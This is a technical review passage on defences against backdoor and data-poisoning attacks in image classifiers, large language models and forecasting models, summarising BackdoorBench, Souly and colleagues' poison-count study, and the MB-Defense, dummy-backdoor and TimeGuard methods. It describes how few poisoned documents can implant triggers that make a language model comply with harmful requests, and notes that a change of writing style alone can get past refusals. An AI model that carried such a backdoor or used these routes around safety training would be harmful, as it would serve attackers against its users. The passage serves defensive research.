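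Some figures appear to come from failed runs, because poisoning is very unlikely to improve accuracy. Spectral Signatures scored 0.1% on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K but 14% to 16% on poisoned versions. The undefended ResNet-18 was also at least six points less accurate on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K than under any attack.

The study covers only images. It lists 16 defences, 13 in the main comparison and three in the case study of detectors. Its abstract also gives the total as 16, but other passages give 15, a discrepancy that matters little for the results. The 16 are a small sample of 183 defences, and all had to have code that ran without much trouble.

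### What BackdoorBench adds

The latest edition of *BackdoorBench*, published in August 2025, provides code for 20 attacks and 32 defences and reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings. The tests set 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four architectures and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and TinyImageNet. Testing every combination would give 15,360 pairings, so about a quarter seem to be missing.

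With 5% of the training data poisoned and a variant of ResNet-18 as the model, most defences weakened the backdoor without a large loss of clean accuracy. These results are much better than those in the 2025 review, probably in part because the datasets were easier. Most defences still did clearly worse on TinyImageNet than on the other three datasets. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blend was difficult to remove on all four datasets, so Blend is a better minimum test despite its age.

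*BackdoorBench* combines the two basic scores in a defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop that the defence causes. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that lowers the ASR from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90% gets 0.955. But a defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to zero by reducing a thousand-class network from 70% accuracy to 0.1% still gets 0.65, more than for leaving the network alone.

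The benchmark also measures how often a network gives triggered images their correct labels. Defences restored the correct label most often on CIFAR-10, which has the fewest classes, and least often on TinyImageNet, which has the most. With 200 classes, a network that no longer predicts the attacker's target label can still predict many other wrong labels.

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences get weaker as the poisoning rate rises. *BackdoorBench* reports that the ASR mostly rises with the rate for DBD, D-ST and filters such as Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, but first rises and then drops sharply for fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse. In one example with the clean-label attack CL, the network backdoored with 5% poison already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. The network backdoored with 10% poison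 classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more and weakened the backdoor.

ABL can go from complete failure to success as the poisoning rate rises, so a study that reports only one rate could find either that it fails or that it works. In a test on CIFAR-10 that used the same attack at both rates, none of the 500 images ABL isolated were poisoned at a 5% rate, while all of them were at 10%.

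Some defences are also more sensitive to their settings than others. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets and Blend at 5% poisoning, changing ABL's or I-BAU's main setting made little difference. NAD needed a strong penalty to remove Blend, but too strong a penalty damaged accuracy. Methods that prune neurons depended heavily on how much they pruned. ABL was stable in this test but collapsed in the 2025 review, so a setting that is safe to vary on one dataset may fail on another.

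### Which comparisons are fair?

Defenders at each level have different resources, so a comparison is fairest between two defences that need the same ones. NAD and I-BAU both repair a finished network with clean images, so NAD's much higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 counts in its favour. ABL and CBD can also be compared fairly, because both need the training set and control of training but no trusted images. Comparing Trap and Replace with them requires a caveat, because Wang and colleagues gave it 2,500 trusted images on CIFAR-10.

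A firm can compare PDB and NAD fairly if it has the training data, controls the training and holds some trusted images. It could use PDB, or train normally and then repair the network with NAD, and measure the accuracy and running time of both. PDB also requires the firm to add its own trigger to every input for as long as the network is in use. A firm that downloads a finished network cannot use PDB, so PDB's score is irrelevant to it.

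Scale-Up and BadExpert are harder to compare with the rest because they reject inputs instead of correcting them, and their errors depend on the threshold for rejection. A fair test would fix the share of clean images each may reject, then compare how many triggered images get through.

Defences with equal ASRs can still differ in safety, because a repaired network may contain a dormant backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* introduces a measure of how much of the original backdoor remains. A comparison between repair and retraining should include such a measure or attempts to reactivate the backdoor. The 2025 review and the main scores in *BackdoorBench* include neither.

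## Do these defences carry over beyond image classifiers?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An attacker can poison either dataset. The trigger might be an odd word, a style of writing or a topic, and the backdoor might make the model insult the user or comply with a request it would normally refuse.

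Many of the defences described so far rely on class labels, which a language model's training text doesn't have. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering look for outliers within a class. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class in turn, but nobody can list every behaviour an attacker might want from a language model. Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* that one text filter, which removes words that correlate strongly with a label, works only for classification.

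Screening inputs is also harder, because the trigger may not be a separate part of the text. ONION, a run-time defence, uses a small language model to find and delete words that make a sentence less natural. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama2-7B, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 84% to 29% when the trigger was a meaningless two-letter word. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the ASR fell only from 96% to 87%.

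Passive defences and HARVEY end by training a new network from scratch. For a large language model, this would mean paying for pretraining twice, so these defences are realistic mainly for fine-tuning. Many users also have no control over pretraining or fine-tuning, because they download the finished parameters or, like customers of a closed fine-tuning service, can reach the model only through an interface.

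### How much poison does a large model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

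Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the perplexity of the output, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

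The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't weaken the attack.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless output, because it is easy to measure in a model that has only been pretrained. A more complicated behaviour might require more poison. They also didn't test whether the backdoor persists after the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

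Their fine-tuning experiments tested a more dangerous behaviour, complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this and varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors from poisoned instruction data that remain active after further fine-tuning on other datasets, so a developer can't count on later training to remove them.

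### What a constant count means for the defender

Defences that assume a minimum poisoning rate do badly here. If a developer isolated 1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, as in anti-backdoor learning (ABL), the isolated set would hold 2.6 billion tokens. Even if all 250 poisoned documents were in that set, they would make up 0.016% of it, so the model would unlearn almost entirely ordinary text.

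The proof behind Spectral Signatures also becomes useless at this scale. If the poisoned share of examples were the same as the poisoned share of tokens, the proof would require a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations between clean and poisoned examples.

A filter's mistakes do less harm when the flagged documents are discarded than when they are unlearned. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would leave 25 of 250 poisoned documents, well below the number that failed to implant a backdoor in the experiments, and the loss of clean text would hardly matter. But an attacker who could plant 2,500 documents would still have 250 left after filtering.

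The developer also needs a way to find the suspect documents. A passive defence could use a small model for this, but the model would have to be trained on all the text. If a 600-million-parameter model were trained on the usual 12 billion tokens, drawn at random from the 260 billion, its training data would include only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents, and it probably wouldn't learn the backdoor. Training it on all 260 billion tokens would take roughly a twentieth of the computation of the main run, which is a lot but may be feasible.

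The guarantee from Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method, covers a number of examples rather than a share of the dataset, so a larger dataset doesn't weaken it. But it would cover 250 inserted documents only if the winning answer led by more than 500 votes. The developer would have to train more than 500 separate language models and run all of them on every prompt.

### Trapping the backdoor during fine-tuning

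*Setting the Trap* (2023), which found that ABL failed to isolate the poison in language models, proposes a honeypot for fine-tuning. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the shallow layers absorb the backdoor and keep the deeper layers from learning it. The decoy branch for image classifiers uses the same idea.

Fine-tuning suits a honeypot because the model has already learned much of what the real task requires. In the decoy-shortcut paper's image experiments, for example, a network pretrained on ImageNet placed poisoned CIFAR-10 images in a fairly isolated region of its latent space, whereas a randomly initialised network mixed them with the clean ones. However, the honeypot method assumes that the pretrained model is clean. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, the deeper layers may already contain it.

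Kim and Lee's 2026 method, MB-Defense, is also for fine-tuning, but the defender plants extra backdoors and then removes them. The defender chooses four two-letter triggers, pairs each with a string of random words as the answer, and puts each into 1% of the fine-tuning data. This is meant to make the model represent the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers similarly.

The defender then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples, which are few enough to check by hand. For an instruction $x$ with the correct answer $y$, let $x_d$ be the instruction with a defensive trigger and $y_d$ the random words. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$, this stage minimises

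$$\ell(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term preserves the ability to follow instructions. The second rewards the model for preferring the correct answer even when the trigger is present. If the triggers share a representation, this should weaken the attacker's backdoor too.

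The next table gives the ASR on Llama2-7B for a backdoor that makes the model insult the user. Fine-mixing replaces half of the parameters with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the result, so the defender needs a clean model from elsewhere.

| Trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 0% |
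| Inserted sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0% |

MB-Defense also kept the ASR below 1% for this backdoor on the newer Qwen3-8B, but the defended model answered only 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data. Kim and Lee used GPT-4o to judge the answers because free-text responses can't be checked against a label.

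The defence's success depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, four triggers reduced the ASR to 0.5% or less for all four attacks. With one trigger, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, the ASR ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A defender might notice the problem, because clean accuracy was about ten points lower with six triggers than with four.

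Kim and Lee tested their defence with 20% of the data poisoned, or about 10,000 examples. They didn't test it at the much lower rate that an attacker who needs only a few hundred poisoned examples would probably use.

### A dummy backdoor, during training and afterwards

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant one backdoor to remove another, and test this during fine-tuning and on finished models. They assume the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do but not what the trigger is. In the main tests, the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests.

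The method relies on different backdoors with the same goal having similar effects inside the model. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues measured the trigger-activated change, which the reconstruction method for image classifiers tries to estimate. For a trigger $t$ and the activations $h_l$ at layer $l$, it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_l(g(x,t))-h_l(x)\big).$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts and $g(x,t)$ is prompt $x$ with trigger $t$ added. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For triggers of different types, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8.

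*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun et al., 2026) reports related evidence from models that were backdoored during pretraining to switch languages when they saw a trigger. The overlap scores imply that three to six of the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. This overlap helps explain why a dummy backdoor might affect the attacker's. It is also a problem for methods such as Fine-Pruning, which look for parts of the network that normal inputs don't use.

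To defend a model during fine-tuning, the defender adds 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a harmful answer. Other examples show refusals to harmful requests without this trigger, so that the model keeps refusing such requests. The model learns the dummy backdoor alongside the attacker's. The defender then removes the dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", each answered with a refusal. To defend a finished model, the defender plants the dummy backdoor in an extra round of fine-tuning and removes it in the same way.

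Iwahana and colleagues tried three kinds of unknown trigger: a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 ordinary ones. Each cell in the table gives the ASR, then a usefulness score out of 10 from GPT-4o, both averaged over the three triggers.

| Model | No defence | Defence during fine-tuning | Defence on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
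| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% / 5.2 | 1.0% / 5.6 | 3.4% / 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% / 5.1 | 2.0% / 5.5 | 1.7% / 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 73% / 4.6 | 0.7% / 4.6 | 0.3% / 4.1 |

At least with this method, someone who has only the model's parameters can remove the backdoor nearly as well as someone who has the training data, and it takes less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Each ASR comes from a single run on 99 prompts, so a difference of one or two points means little. Usefulness was higher with the training-time defence in all nine comparisons. This may be because the other defence fine-tunes the finished model again on harmful requests, with no ordinary instructions mixed in.

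The dummy trigger makes fine-tuning on refusals much more effective. On the finished Llama model, fine-tuning without it left an ASR of 58% for the random string, 88% for Shakespearean style and 24% for the sentence structure, compared with 1%, 7% and 2% for the dummy method. BEEAR, which resembles trigger reconstruction, searches for a change at an inner layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. BEEAR left ASRs of 8%, 59% and 16%, and usefulness fell to 1.6 for the random string.

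The defence works much less well if the defender wrongly assumes what the attacker's goal is. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user but the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy left the attacker's backdoor with an ASR of 62% on Llama, 48% on Qwen and 84% on Mistral. The dummy trigger worked at most 2% of the time afterwards, so a defender who tested only that trigger would wrongly conclude that the defence had succeeded. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different goals, but this would take longer and could make the model less useful. They also note that the possible goals are essentially unlimited.

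Part of the ASR for Shakespearean style may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because rewriting a request in a different style may be enough to get past a refusal. In a separate test with Biblical style as the dummy trigger, the models failed to refuse 72% to 86% of harmful requests in that style before the defender planted the dummy, even though their backdoors used other triggers. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to make the backdoor's internal effects differ from the dummy's.

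### Forecasting models

Time-series forecasting differs from image classification in other ways. The model predicts the next values of several series, or channels, from their recent values. In the training data, an attacker can overwrite a short stretch of some channels with a trigger and the values after it with a target pattern. The model then learns to forecast that pattern whenever the trigger appears.

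In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 existing defences to this task. In their main tests, they poisoned 3% of the time points and 30% of the channels. They scored training-level defences and repairs with a version of BackdoorBench's effectiveness rate that uses forecasting error. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. The table shows results on a traffic dataset for a fixed random trigger and for BackTime, an attack that generates a different trigger for each input.

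| Type of defence | Methods | Random trigger | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | Spectral Signatures, TED, TED++ | 0.50–0.53 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Training, based on losses | ABL, ESTI | 0.45–0.49 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Training, with a defensive backdoor | PDB | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Repair with clean data | Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD | 0.60–0.63 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Repair by reconstructing a trigger | IMS | 0.47 | 0.51 |
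| Channel-by-channel training | TimeGuard | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Run-time detectors did little better than chance and made forecasting 4 to 100 times slower. Only PDB and the repairs that use trusted clean data gave partial protection, and PDB needs such data too.

The filters failed partly because they evaluate each window of time as a whole. If most of the channels in a window are clean, they mask the poison in the others. ABL failed because the losses on poisoned and clean windows became similar within a few epochs. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting continuous values instead of choosing a class. Neighbouring windows also overlap, so many contain only part of the poison and are neither clearly clean nor clearly poisoned.

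TimeGuard, their own defence, makes a separate decision for each channel at each time point. The model trains only on the combinations in a trusted pool, which the defender builds without any known clean data. For the initial pool, a combination must pass two tests:

- A second model, trained to reconstruct the past from the future, has a low error on it. The attacker's pattern links a trigger to what follows, but usually not the other way round.
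- It differs from its nearest neighbours in the same channel. Poisoned stretches tend to resemble each other because they share a trigger and a target pattern.

The defender then expands the pool to half the data by selecting the most distinctive combinations and then keeping those with the lowest loss. When Nguyen and colleagues made the same decisions for whole windows, the score fell to about 0.5, so the method depends on working channel by channel. When they expanded the pool using loss alone, the score was only about 0.6.

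On the traffic data, TimeGuard raised the error on ordinary forecasts by less than 3% and took 1.6 times as long as normal training. It defended fairly well against an attacker who tried to pass both tests, scoring 0.74. It did less well on ETTm1, another standard dataset, where it matched PDB's score of 0.65 against BackTime and raised the error on ordinary forecasts by 14%.

These scores are better when forecasts are far from the attacker's pattern, whether or not the forecasts are accurate. A model can therefore score well even if it makes wild forecasts when the input contains a trigger.
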